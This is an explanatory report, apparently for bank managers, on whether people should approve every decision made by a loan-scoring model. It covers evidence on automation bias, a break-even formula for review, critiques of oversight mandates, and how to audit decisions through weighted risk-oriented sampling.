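Overall, people and AI working together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The loss was larger when AI was the better performer alone (−0.54), but when people were better alone, the combination beat both (+0.46). People with AI's help also outperformed people working alone, by 0.64 on average. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that its model makes underwriters more accurate, even if the model would make better decisions without them.

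Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, and when they worked with the AI, the results were less accurate than the AI's alone. They were better than the AI at identifying birds, and its help made them more accurate still. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

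A study of recruiters shows a similar loss among professionals. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from the early 2020s, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew each person's real test score. Some recruiters worked alone, while others had advice from an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins used the paper's results to calculate how often each group was right.

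| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Screening applications, weaker AI | 75% | 72% | 75% |
| Screening applications, stronger AI | 85% | 72% | 74% |

The recruiters received advice that was 85% accurate, but their decisions were about 74% accurate. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That conclusion follows if accuracy is the only aim and the AI has all the relevant information, which was true in the experiment but isn't always true in lending.

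Most of these experiments tested older kinds of AI. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on 26 October 2026 that covers only generative AI. They combined results from 420 papers and again found that people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). Among the 171 results that also included AI alone, people working with AI fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so individual numbers may be wrong. The general pattern is more credible because it agrees with the earlier, manual analysis.

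The experiments behind these averages differ widely. In an experiment with a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025) found that giving a banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not lower its quality. Customers were also more likely to follow the advice when a banker had been involved. Human involvement can therefore have commercial value even when it corrects few errors, but customers may trust a decision more than the review justifies.

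### Why errors get past reviewers

One cause of automation bias is that checking takes effort, which seems pointless when the model is good. Dell'Acqua models the reviewer's choice. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1 to her, careful checking always finds the right answer but takes effort that subtracts k from that value, and the machine is wrong with probability q. She gets 1 − k if she checks and 1 − q on average if she accepts the output, so she checks only when q is greater than k.

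With k at 0.05, a reviewer at the hypothetical lender would carefully check cases near the cut-off, where 8% of decisions are wrong, and unusual cases, where 20% are. She would sign the routine cases unread because only 1% are wrong. This is a sensible use of her effort, but the bank and its customers would suffer the consequences of the 900 errors among those cases. If developers improved the model, she would sign even more files unread.

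The recruiters behaved much as this predicts. Those with the stronger AI spent less time on each application and followed its advice more often than those with the weaker one. They were also less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that took their stated confidence into account. Collins doubts that this difference would replicate, but he has more faith in the finding on time and effort. The two groups had also read differently worded descriptions of their AI, so the wording may have influenced them as much as the AI's accuracy did.

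Rare errors are hard to notice even when people are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The study involved no AI, and reading a loan file is different from scanning an image. But the model is also wrong in 1% of the hypothetical lender's routine cases, and a reviewer who has just seen 99 correct decisions has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

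Time pressure makes reviewers worse at catching errors. In a review of earlier research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automated systems poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it. Much of the research concerned aircraft and industrial controls, not machine learning, but a reviewer with two minutes per file and customers waiting works under similar conditions.

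Reviewers also rarely find out whether they were right. Declined applicants leave no repayment record, and the bank may not tell an underwriter when a loan she approved fails a year later. The bankers and recruiters whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained about this lack of feedback and asked for better guidance on when to override. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had the unusual advantage of being told whether they were right on each of the first 12 applications.

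Some reviewers may notice a problem and still say nothing. In the same interviews, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Such a reviewer might correct a mistyped income but would probably not challenge a cut-off that unfairly excludes self-employed people.

### From short experiments to a bank's review team

Online workers with little at stake may review less carefully than bank staff. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that such workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. But the professional bankers and recruiters in the experiments also did worse than the AI would have done alone.

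The difference in error rates is a bigger problem. The AI was wrong 15% to 27% of the time in the recruitment, hotel and bird tasks, while the hypothetical lender's model is wrong in 1.94% of cases. None of these experiments shows what share of errors a trained underwriter would catch at that lower rate. She might catch a smaller share because errors are rarer, or a larger one if the remaining errors are obvious to a person, such as an income with a missing zero.

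The sessions were also short. Participants judged 12 pairs of applicants or 44 applications, which a busy reviewer might get through in a morning. Over months, a reviewer could learn the model's weak points or stop looking for them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments that measure how people's behaviour changes as they see more of an algorithm's output. A bank could run such a test by adding files with known errors to the queue and recording how many its staff catch in the first week and in the sixth month.

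The age of the lending experiments matters less than it would for experiments on chatbots, because they used boosted trees, random forests and a neural network, and banks still use these kinds of models to decide on credit.

### What has improved review

The best-supported way to help reviewers catch errors is to give them information that the model lacks. For a self-employed applicant, that could mean recent invoices or a phone call about an unusual month. A reviewer who sees only the model's data mostly replaces its judgement with their own. Experiments suggest that explanations of the score are a poor substitute for the extra information.

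Lenders can also encourage staff to disagree with the model. Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment on loan evaluation in an interview with his own university, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026). Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. The hypothetical lender's manager does the opposite by questioning reviewers whenever they override the model. But lenders that encourage disagreement also have to check the results, since participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often disagreed with the model and lost money as a result.

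Another method is to have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the model's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 online participants, who chose substitute ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. They also tried making people wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did but did not eliminate it, and people liked them less. Having reviewers decide first would also use up most of the time a model saves a bank, so it suits a few hundred large loans better than 90,000 routine ones.

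Training works better when trainees see the machine fail. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, so telling staff to stay alert is unlikely to help much. But in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey showed some participants a faulty diagnosis from an automated aid while training them to use it. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. The experiment had only 24 participants, and some still followed wrong advice.

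In a 2007 follow-up on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. A bank could copy this by starting each shift with 20 old files, half of which the model got wrong, and showing reviewers the correct answers. Reviewers would also get some of the feedback that comes too late or not at all with real loans.

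A bank can also divide the work between people and models. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, but they warn that other features of those experiments could explain the link. In lending, an underwriter could verify an applicant's income and debts, correct any errors and let the model recalculate the score. She would then spend her time on facts she can check instead of trying to predict default better than the model does.

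Overrides need checking too, because they can introduce the reviewer's own bias. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend setting clear guidelines on when to override and regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias. The lender could require a short reason for each override, such as "payslip shows higher income", and have a second person reassess a sample without knowing who made the change. If one reviewer overturns far more rejections of applicants of her own nationality than her colleagues do, and the documents do not support her reasons, the lender should correct those decisions and retrain or replace her.

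## When does approving each decision do more good than harm?

Having a person approve each decision does more good than harm when the money saved by correcting wrong decisions exceeds the money lost by reversing right ones plus the cost of the reviewers' time. This is likely for large loans to borrowers whom the staff know. It is unlikely for small loans that an accurate model decides in bulk, because reviewers have few errors to correct and many right decisions they could mistakenly reverse.

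### The argument against universal approval

The argument against having a person approve every output of an opaque model has three premises:

1. Approval protects the customer and the bank only if the approver can tell wrong decisions from right ones.
2. An approver who cannot follow the model, and knows nothing about the case beyond the model's inputs, cannot tell them apart.
3. Her signature still costs money, delays the decision and gives false assurance that somebody has checked it.

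If all three are true, a bank that requires such approvals makes its decisions slower and dearer but no better.

The first premise follows mostly from arithmetic. If the hypothetical lender's reviewers reversed 5% of its 100,000 monthly decisions at random, they would correct 97 of the 1,940 wrong decisions and spoil 4,903 of the 98,060 right ones. Reversing nothing would avoid that damage but leave all 1,940 errors in place.

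The second premise is too strong. A reviewer with the same data as the model can sometimes spot its mistakes, though experiments suggest she will miss many. The useful question is how well she must distinguish the model's correct decisions from its incorrect ones for her review to be worth having.

### The break-even point

Let e be the model's error rate, h the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of its right decisions that they wrongly reverse. If L is the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of reviewing one file, then

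net gain per decision = L · (e·h − (1 − e)·f) − c

Here e·h is the share of all decisions that reviewers correct, and (1 − e)·f is the share that they spoil. Even if their time were free, review would help only when

h / f > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is the number of right decisions the model makes for each wrong one, so the more accurate the model is, the better its reviewers have to be.

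| Group | Error rate | Minimum h/f | Limit on f if reviewers catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine cases | 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| B: cases near the cut-off | 8% | 11.5 | 4.3% |
| C: unusual or large cases | 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| All | 1.94% | 50.5 | 1.0% |

Across all 100,000 decisions, reviewers who catch half the errors correct 970. If they also reverse 1% of the right decisions, they introduce 981 new errors and leave the lender slightly worse off. Keeping wrong reversals below that rate would be hard. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the stronger AI were 74% accurate and the AI was 85% accurate, so they must have overridden at least 13% of its right answers. Their AI was wrong far more often than the lender's model, so they had more reason to disagree with it, but the lender's reviewers would still need to reverse right decisions many times less often than the recruiters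 did.

Suppose reviewers catch half the errors in every group and wrongly reverse 2% of the right decisions. In group A they correct 450 decisions and wrongly reverse 1,782. In group B they correct 320 and wrongly reverse 147, and in group C they correct 200 and wrongly reverse 32. Reviewing every decision would therefore raise the monthly total of wrong decisions from 1,940 to 2,931, while reviewing only groups B and C would reduce it to 1,599. In practice both rates would differ between groups, and the unusual cases in group C may be the hardest for people too.

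A bank can apply this test without knowing how many errors its reviewers miss. When all errors cost the same, review improves the decisions only if more than half of the overrides are right. The bank can estimate that share by re-assessing a sample of overridden files. In the example where people review everything, only a third of their overrides are right.

### Staff costs and unequal losses

At ten minutes a file, a reviewer gets through about 40 files a day and 800 a month, so the lender would need 125 reviewers to approve every decision. If each reviewer costs £4,000 a month, a review costs £5 and reviewing every file costs £500,000 a month. Even if reviewers caught all 900 errors in group A and never reversed a right decision, each error corrected there would cost £500. In group C, the figure would be £25. Applicants who now get an answer in seconds might also have to wait until the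 next working day.

Whether £500 is too much depends on L, which differs between a bad approval and a bad refusal. The £8,000 loan in the earlier example makes a £600 profit if it is repaid and a £5,400 loss if the borrower defaults. If the model approves an applicant whose risk of default, on careful re-assessment, is 30%, the bank can expect to lose £1,200. If the model refuses an applicant whose risk is really 4%, the bank gives up an expected profit of £360.

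A reviewer who checks approvals therefore saves the bank £1,200 when she is right to override one and costs it £360 when she is wrong. Before staff costs, her review saves money if more than 23% of her overrides are right (360 / (360 + 1,200)). For a reviewer who checks refusals, the amounts are reversed and the threshold is 77%. A bank that considers only its own gains and losses has good reason to check approvals but little reason to check refusals.

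Counting the applicant's losses can change this. If a wrongly refused applicant borrows elsewhere and pays £1,500 more in interest, the total loss is £1,860, and the threshold for checking refusals falls from 77% to 39%. Counting the harm to borrowers who get loans they can't afford would push the threshold back up. Managers have to decide whose losses count before they can judge whether review is worthwhile.

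By this formula, having a person approve every decision can be worthwhile when loans are large. Suppose the private bank with forty mortgage applications a month has a model that is wrong in 5% of them. Its reviewers catch 60% of the errors and reverse 1% of the right decisions. If a wrong decision costs £20,000 and a thorough review costs £150, the net gain is 20,000 × (0.03 − 0.0095) − 150, or £260 per application. The bank would break even if its reviewers caught only about a third of the errors.

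### Green's critique of oversight mandates

The formula leaves out the false assurance in the third premise, but that assurance may do the most damage. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, which is close to approval of each decision. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe.

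His evidence includes cases of people trusting algorithms too much and of people overriding them too often. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

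As an example of false assurance, Green discusses a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. Green argues that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that the court, which didn't trust the tool alone, had little evidence that adding a judge made it trustworthy. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time and his department had chosen to use it.

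A bank could make the same mistake by listing "a person approves every decision" as a safeguard in a launch memo when nobody has measured which errors that person catches. Managers who rely on that safeguard may test the model less.

Green also criticises guidance that treats near-constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Taking such guidance too literally could add errors. If the lender's managers told reviewers to reverse 5% of routine decisions to prove their independence, they would reverse 4,500 a month. At most 900 of those decisions could have been wrong originally, so the reviewers would create at least 3,600 new errors.

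Green's proposal that owners improve or stop using an algorithm that needs many overrides is too strict for lending. Some relevant facts, such as the reason for a self-employed applicant's one bad month, may not be recorded until someone calls the applicant. Rebuilding a model can also take months, and reviewers can correct some of its errors in the meantime. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

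His claim about false assurance is plausible but hard to measure. He supports it with cases but does not compare agencies that have an oversight mandate with similar ones that don't. Without a mandate, some agencies might adopt the same algorithms and check nothing. Unlike police forces, banks lose money on bad loans, so they have their own reason to look for wrong approvals, but much less reason to look for wrong refusals.

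Green would still keep people involved, but before a public agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an accountable body would then have to approve its use. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, he would let it decide mostly or entirely alone, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. The £8,000 loan comes close to this description because the decision depends largely on predicting default. Deciding whether a borrower who has lost her job can skip three payments requires more discretion. A private bank has no electorate to consult, but it could easily meet his demand for evidence by measuring h and f before it counts approval as a safeguard.

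### Reasons to require approval anyway

Requiring a person to approve each decision does more good than harm where reviewers know things that the model doesn't. Corporate lending is the clearest case. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) argues that a credit file should prove that someone who understood the borrower made the decision, and that AI can help prepare the file but cannot take that person's place. A banker who has visited a factory may know that its largest customer is about to leave. Corporate loans are also few and large, so the potential loss from a mistake justifies the time she spends on each one.

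Reviewers of app-based loans could also get more facts by phone, but if a call tripled the time per file, the lender would need about 340 people for its routine cases alone. It makes more sense to send reviewers fewer files so that they have time to call.

A reviewer can also spot absurd results without understanding the model, such as an £8,000 loan to someone with a recorded income of £90 a year. She would almost never reverse a right decision by doing this, so she would easily pass the test for h/f. But if such checks caught 5% of the errors in group A, the lender would pay £450,000 a month to correct 45 decisions, or £10,000 each. A fixed rule could send a person only the files of applicants whose income is lower than their rent, at almost no cost. A rule catches only the absurdities that somebody thought of, though, which is a reason to keep people reading some ordinary files.

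Another objection is that the bank owes customers a human decision out of respect, even if it is no more accurate. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and the view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. The formula can't settle this, because someone who believes in such a duty will think the bank should bear the cost of review to meet it. However, a reviewer who signs without reading the file shows the applicant no respect. She needs someone who will listen to her and can change the result, and she is unlikely to want this if the bank has just approved her loan. If the lender refuses 30% of applications, having a person decide every refusal would take about 38 reviewers at ten minutes a file, and more if they spoke to the applicants.

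Requiring approval might also slow a bank that is about to deploy a model recklessly, because it would first have to hire 125 people. Some banks probably need slowing down. In the survey Gibson reported, only 18% of banks had fully operational AI governance processes, 26% had no dedicated policy on AI model risk, and 92% had at least one large language model developed or running outside formal governance. The survey's sponsors have an interest in raising alarm, but it would be worrying even if only half as many banks had such models.

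Still, requiring approval for every decision is a poor way to slow a model's use. It costs the bank as much for a good model as for a bad one, and a manager can undo the slowdown by cutting the time per file to two minutes. Requiring approval only while a model is new works better, because nobody yet knows its true error rate. Ten underwriters could carefully assess the first 2,000 decisions in a week, before any took effect. This would prevent some harm and give the bank a first estimate of e. The bank could then stop requiring approval for the kinds of case where errors proved rare.

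### Where bankers and supervisors stand

Bankers disagreed about this well before the current wave of AI. *Banks split on human oversight of AI models*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported that most firms supervised their machine-learning models, while one expert thought models could be trusted to make decisions. Stephen Hsu, then head of model risk management at the American lender Pacific Western Bank, did not want a model to decide without supervision. He expected regulators to be the first to ask questions, and thought they would probably prefer that a machine didn't make the decision.

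Some regulators have since moved away from approving each decision. Alexander reports that the officials who put overall accountability first in May 2026 considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. Firms' doubts also centre on newer systems. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that AI agents challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop, and members of the AI Consortium thought the idea might become increasingly strained. None of these remarks was about conventional loan-scoring models, for which approving each decision is at least technically feasible.

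The European Banking Authority wants more human checking. In The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, its head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, said that people should check AI credit assessments at numerous points in a chain of AI processes, not just at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui asked for less oversight of identity checks and fraud detection, where he said banks must retain "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". This means that a person supervises the system and steps in only for exceptions, so even this relatively strict authority does not seem to want a person to approve every output.

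Money also influences the debate. Executives looking for savings have an interest in finding review useless, and a compliance team may have an interest in keeping a signature that protects it. The same article reports that Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030 as it adopts AI, and that HSBC is looking into cutting around 20,000 jobs. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent for bank customer service, compared with 20% to 25% for the language model. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, but he wants banks to be able to say which risk it controls.

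Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported that bank leaders and industry observers were starting to worry about workers who miss mistakes because the AI is right most of the time. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only six of roughly thirty banks in a benchmarking study used tools to monitor whether human review of generative AI works. The six were four of the six global systemically important banks that answered and two smaller challengers, and they tracked figures such as how many errors reviewers detected. The sample is small, but the other banks would struggle to show that their reviewers correct more decisions than they make worse.

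## How can a bank check decisions by risk-oriented sampling?

A bank can check its model by having people re-assess a share of the model's decisions each month. In risk-oriented sampling, the bank takes more files from the groups where errors are more likely or more costly. It also takes some at random from every other group, so that it can estimate how many wrong decisions remain undetected. With 4,000 reviews a month, the hypothetical lender could find about 525 of its 1,940 wrong decisions this way, compared with about 78 if it chose all the files at random.

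### Precedents in auditing and stockbroking

International Standard on Auditing 530, which auditors follow in many countries, lets them check a company's accounts by testing a sample, as long as every item has a chance of selection. When they test individual amounts, they must project the errors they find onto all the items, not just the sample. They must count a selected item as an error if they cannot carry out the planned check, for instance because the paperwork is missing, and no other check will do. They may dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances. A bank needs similar rules, because staff who dislike a finding will be tempted to swap the file or explain the error away.

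Self-regulatory bodies once required American securities firms to review all of their brokers' correspondence about securities transactions. This requirement ended in 1998 because the growth of email had made it difficult to meet, according to *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) from the bodies' successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Firms could then review a sample of their ordinary correspondence and choose its size. FINRA sets no minimum percentage, but the sample must be reasonable for the firm's size, business and customers, and a broker with a disciplinary record may warrant a higher rate than colleagues. Opening a message does not count as reviewing it, and the firm must record who reviewed which message, when, and what they did about any serious problem.

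FINRA's *3110. Supervision* allows the same approach for trades. A firm does not have to examine each transaction in detail if it has a reasonably designed system for focusing on the areas with the most violations and the greatest risks. The firm keeps final responsibility for supervision, whichever transactions it samples.

Stricter rules still applied to advertisements and other communications to large numbers of retail customers, which a qualified supervisor generally had to approve before use. In July 2026 FINRA (2026) proposed to replace that requirement with risk-based supervision, partly because of generative AI, and invited comments until 11 September. *FINRA Eyes Rules Overhaul for Retail Communications*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields, explains that a firm that stopped reviewing everything in advance would have to train its staff, document the training, and check afterwards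 that staff follow its procedures.

It made sense to keep advance approval for advertisements longer than for emails, because one bad advertisement can mislead thousands of people. A new version of a loan model can also harm thousands, so a bank should approve each version before use, even if it only samples the model's later decisions.

### Defining errors and choosing the files

Before drawing any files, the bank must write down what counts as an error. The hypothetical lender might count two kinds separately: decisions that an experienced underwriter would reverse, and correct refusals for which it gave the customer the wrong reason. A combined error rate would be hard to interpret. *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gives a similar example. Examiners who test 230 mortgages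 against three consumer laws count the violations of each law separately, because a combined rate would not help them reach a conclusion.

The bank then groups its decisions by how likely an error is and how much it would cost. If the loss from an error grows with the size of the loan, a £30,000 loan with a 3% chance of a wrong decision deserves more attention than a £1,000 loan with a 10% chance. The three groups in the lender's sample reflect likelihood more than cost, but the lender could split group C so that reviewers always see the largest loans. It could also create a group for a product it launched last month, or for self-employed applicants if earlier reviews found many errors among them.

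Next, the bank sets a review rate for each group. The rate can be very low for routine cases, but if it is zero, the bank will never learn how many of those decisions are wrong. Within each group, software should choose the files at random. If a manager picks 500 routine files that look interesting, she may find more errors, but she can't use those files to estimate the error rate for the other 89,500.

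The OCC applies this distinction strictly. In one of its examples, examiners use judgement to choose 24 of 100 commercial loans, including the four that look most likely to be wrong, and find five errors. They can report five errors in the 24 loans, but they are not allowed to estimate what share of the 100 is wrong. The lender's design avoids this problem because it uses judgement to set the sampling rate for each group, then selects files within the group at random.

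### Reviewing without the model's answer

Reviewers should judge each file without seeing the model's score or decision, so that they can't just agree with it. The bank should mix approvals with refusals and give reviewers verified documents and the application as it stood when the model decided. It should leave out anything that happened later, because a reviewer who knows that a borrower has stopped paying will probably find something wrong with the application.

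When a reviewer disagrees with the model's decision, either may be wrong. Suppose reviewers catch half the errors and object to 2% of the right decisions, as in the earlier example. In 500 routine files they would object to about 12, and the lender would estimate the error rate in group A at 2.5% when it is 1%. A second underwriter should therefore assess every disputed file, again without seeing the model's decision or the first reviewer's. She should also assess a random sample of the files on which the reviewer agreed with the model's decision, since both may have missed the same error.

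### Weighting the results

Because the lender reviews some groups far more heavily than others, it can't just divide the errors it finds by the files it reviews. It has to weight each error by the inverse of the probability that it would select that file:

estimated number of wrong decisions = Σ 1 / πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the selection probability of file i, and the sum runs over the wrong decisions that reviewers find. Suppose the lender reviews all 2,000 files in group C, 1,500 of the 8,000 in group B and 500 of the 90,000 in group A. If its reviewers are perfect, they will find about 400 errors in group C, 120 in group B and 5 in group A. Each error in group C counts once, each in group B counts 5.33 times (8,000 / 1,500), and each in group A counts 180 times (90,000 / 500). The estimate is 400 + 640 + 900 = 1,940, which is correct. Without the weights, the lender would divide 525 by 4,000 and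 report an error rate of 13%, almost seven times the true rate.

### What 4,000 reviews can find

At ten minutes a file, 4,000 reviews a month would need five people and cost £20,000, compared with 125 people and £500,000 for reviewing everything. Even if careful re-assessment took half an hour a file, the lender would need only 15 people. The usefulness of the reviews depends on how the lender divides them among the groups.

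| Design | Files from A | Files from B | Files from C | Wrong decisions found | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 3,600 | about 320 | about 80 | 78 | 0.21 points |
| Mostly high-risk | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 525 | 0.40 points |
| Balanced | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.21 points |

The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate because of chance. For a sample drawn separately from each group, it is

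SE = √( Σ Wₕ² · [eₕ(1 − eₕ) / nₕ] · [1 − nₕ / Nₕ] )

where, for group h, Wₕ is its share of all decisions, eₕ its error rate, nₕ the number of files reviewed and Nₕ the number of decisions. The last bracket is zero for a group that the lender reviews completely, because nothing about that group is left to chance.

The mostly high-risk design finds nearly seven times as many errors as the simple random one, at £38 each instead of £256. Its estimate of the overall error rate is much less precise, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from group A. Reviewers expect to find five errors there but could easily find three or eight. Each error counts as 180 in the estimate for the group, which would then be 540 or 1,440 instead of 900. The usual 95% range for the whole lender runs from about 1.2% to 2.7%, compared with 1.5% to 2.4% for the simple random sample.

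A lender that cut group A from its sample would find slightly more errors this month, but it could not notice if the routine error rate doubled. That doubling would add 900 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as in all of group C.

The balanced design is a good compromise, because it is as precise as the simple random sample and finds nearly four times as many errors. The lender could also keep the mostly high-risk design and combine several months of reviews. Over six months it would review 3,000 routine files, and the standard error of the average rate would fall to about 0.16 points. This only works if the lender doesn't change the model or attract a different kind of applicant during those months.

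All these figures assume that reviewers never miss an error. If they miss half, the lender will underestimate its error rate by half. A larger sample won't correct this, but planting files with known errors would reveal that reviewers are missing some.

Even if reviewers make no mistakes and the sample consists mostly of high-risk decisions, 1,415 wrong decisions remain uncorrected each month. The lender can reduce that number by finding out why each error happened. If reviewers find a refusal based on a loan that the applicant had already repaid, staff can search the other 99,999 decisions for the same mistake in the data. They can also use complaints to find further cases.

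### Reviewing before or after a decision takes effect

Reviewing a file before the decision takes effect lets the bank prevent an error instead of repairing the damage later, but it delays an answer that the customer could otherwise have within seconds. The hypothetical lender should therefore hold the largest approvals in group C until someone has reviewed them, and can review most refusals and routine approvals afterwards.

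Reviews carried out after a decision should still be prompt. A wrongly refused applicant may take a more expensive loan elsewhere within a day or two, and correcting the decision a month later would do little for her. When firms set deadlines for reviewing correspondence, FINRA asks them to consider how far delay would make the review less useful. Staff can review card payments only after the decision, even if they check just a sample.

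A bank that reviews some files before customers hear the decision has to keep the model's original decision on record. Otherwise, when an underwriter corrects a wrong refusal, the final records will show a correct approval and the model will look more accurate than it is.

Sampling also doesn't change the legal status of the decisions that nobody reviewed. They are still solely automated, so the customers they affect are still entitled to the safeguards in EU and UK law.

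### Deciding in advance how to respond

Managers who see a bad result may conclude that the standard was too strict. The bank should therefore decide beforehand which results will lead it to review more files, change the cut-off or stop using the model. The Financial Stability Board prefers that firms set performance thresholds for AI systems in general before they see any outputs. In the OCC's own examinations, examiners choose a tolerance rate (the error rate they want to show the bank does not exceed) and a confidence level of at least 90%, and must not change either once they have selected the files.

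The hypothetical lender might adopt these rules for the mostly high-risk design:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| 11 or more errors in the 500 routine files | Draw 2,000 new routine files at random within a week |
| The new sample puts the routine error rate above 2% | Let the model decide alone only on loans up to £5,000 until developers find the cause |
| Near the cut-off, wrong approvals cost far more than wrong refusals | Lower the cut-off from 10% to 9% |
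| Several errors share a cause | Search all decisions since the model's launch and correct those affected |
| Strong evidence of unlawful discrimination | Stop the model and return to last year's scorecard |

The trigger of 11 errors balances false alarms against missed problems. If the routine error rate is still 1%, chance alone will produce 11 or more errors in about one month in 75, so the lender will rarely pay for an unnecessary second sample. If the rate has risen to 3%, the rule has about an 88% chance of detecting the rise in a given month. If the rate has only doubled to 2%, the chance is about 42%, and the lender may need two or three months to notice. A lender that can't accept this delay should review more routine files or lower the trigger and accept more false alarms.

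The second sample has to use new files. If staff kept adding files to the first sample until the average looked acceptable, they would bias the result. The OCC likewise requires its examiners to draw a new sample if they want to test more items. In its example, examiners test 31 loans from three sales channels and find two errors, both among the five loans from the smallest channel. Five loans are too few to estimate that channel's error rate, but the examiners may draw a new sample from that channel alone.

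### Rare faults and samples with no errors

A sample without errors can reassure managers more than it should. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the probability of finding no errors in n randomly chosen files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the number of error-free files the bank needs before it can say, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

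This is the formula behind the OCC's table of sample sizes, which requires 299 files for a tolerance rate of 1%. For 0.1%, the formula gives 2,995. So if reviewers find nothing wrong in 3,000 files, the bank can only conclude that its error rate is probably below about 0.1%. For a lender with 100,000 decisions a month, that could still mean up to 100 wrong decisions a month. Large banks benefit because the number of files needed hardly depends on the bank's size. A lender with a million decisions could draw the same conclusion about its error rate by reviewing 3,000 files.

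Errors in a small sample leave even more doubt. In another of the OCC's examples, examiners find two errors in 29 loans, or 7%. With 95% confidence, they can say only that the error rate for the whole portfolio is no higher than 20.16%.

A sample can miss faults that affect very few people. Suppose the model mishandles one decision in 10,000, perhaps because it misreads the income of applicants who are paid in a foreign currency. A random sample of 4,000 decisions has a 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%, chance of including at least one of these cases. If they all fall in group A, the mostly high-risk design has only about a 5% chance. Six months of random samples would raise the chance from 33% to about 91%, but by then 60 applicants would have received a wrong decision, and the reviewer might still treat the case as an isolated mistake. Developers can find this kind of fault much faster by running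 made-up applications with foreign incomes through the model before launch.

### When the model is confident and wrong

If a bank selects only files with scores near the cut-off for human review, reviewers will find many errors there but miss those in files with scores far from it. For example, if the credit agency's data wrongly shows that an applicant has three missed payments, the model may put her risk at 35%, well above the cut-off, and refuse her. Her file would then be left among the routine cases, with hundreds of correct refusals.

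To catch such mistakes, a bank can base some of its groups on information that doesn't come from the model. It could review files where an older scorecard produces a different decision, or where the applicant's recorded debts have changed sharply in a month. The bank still needs the random share of routine files, because nobody can list every way a model might be wrong.

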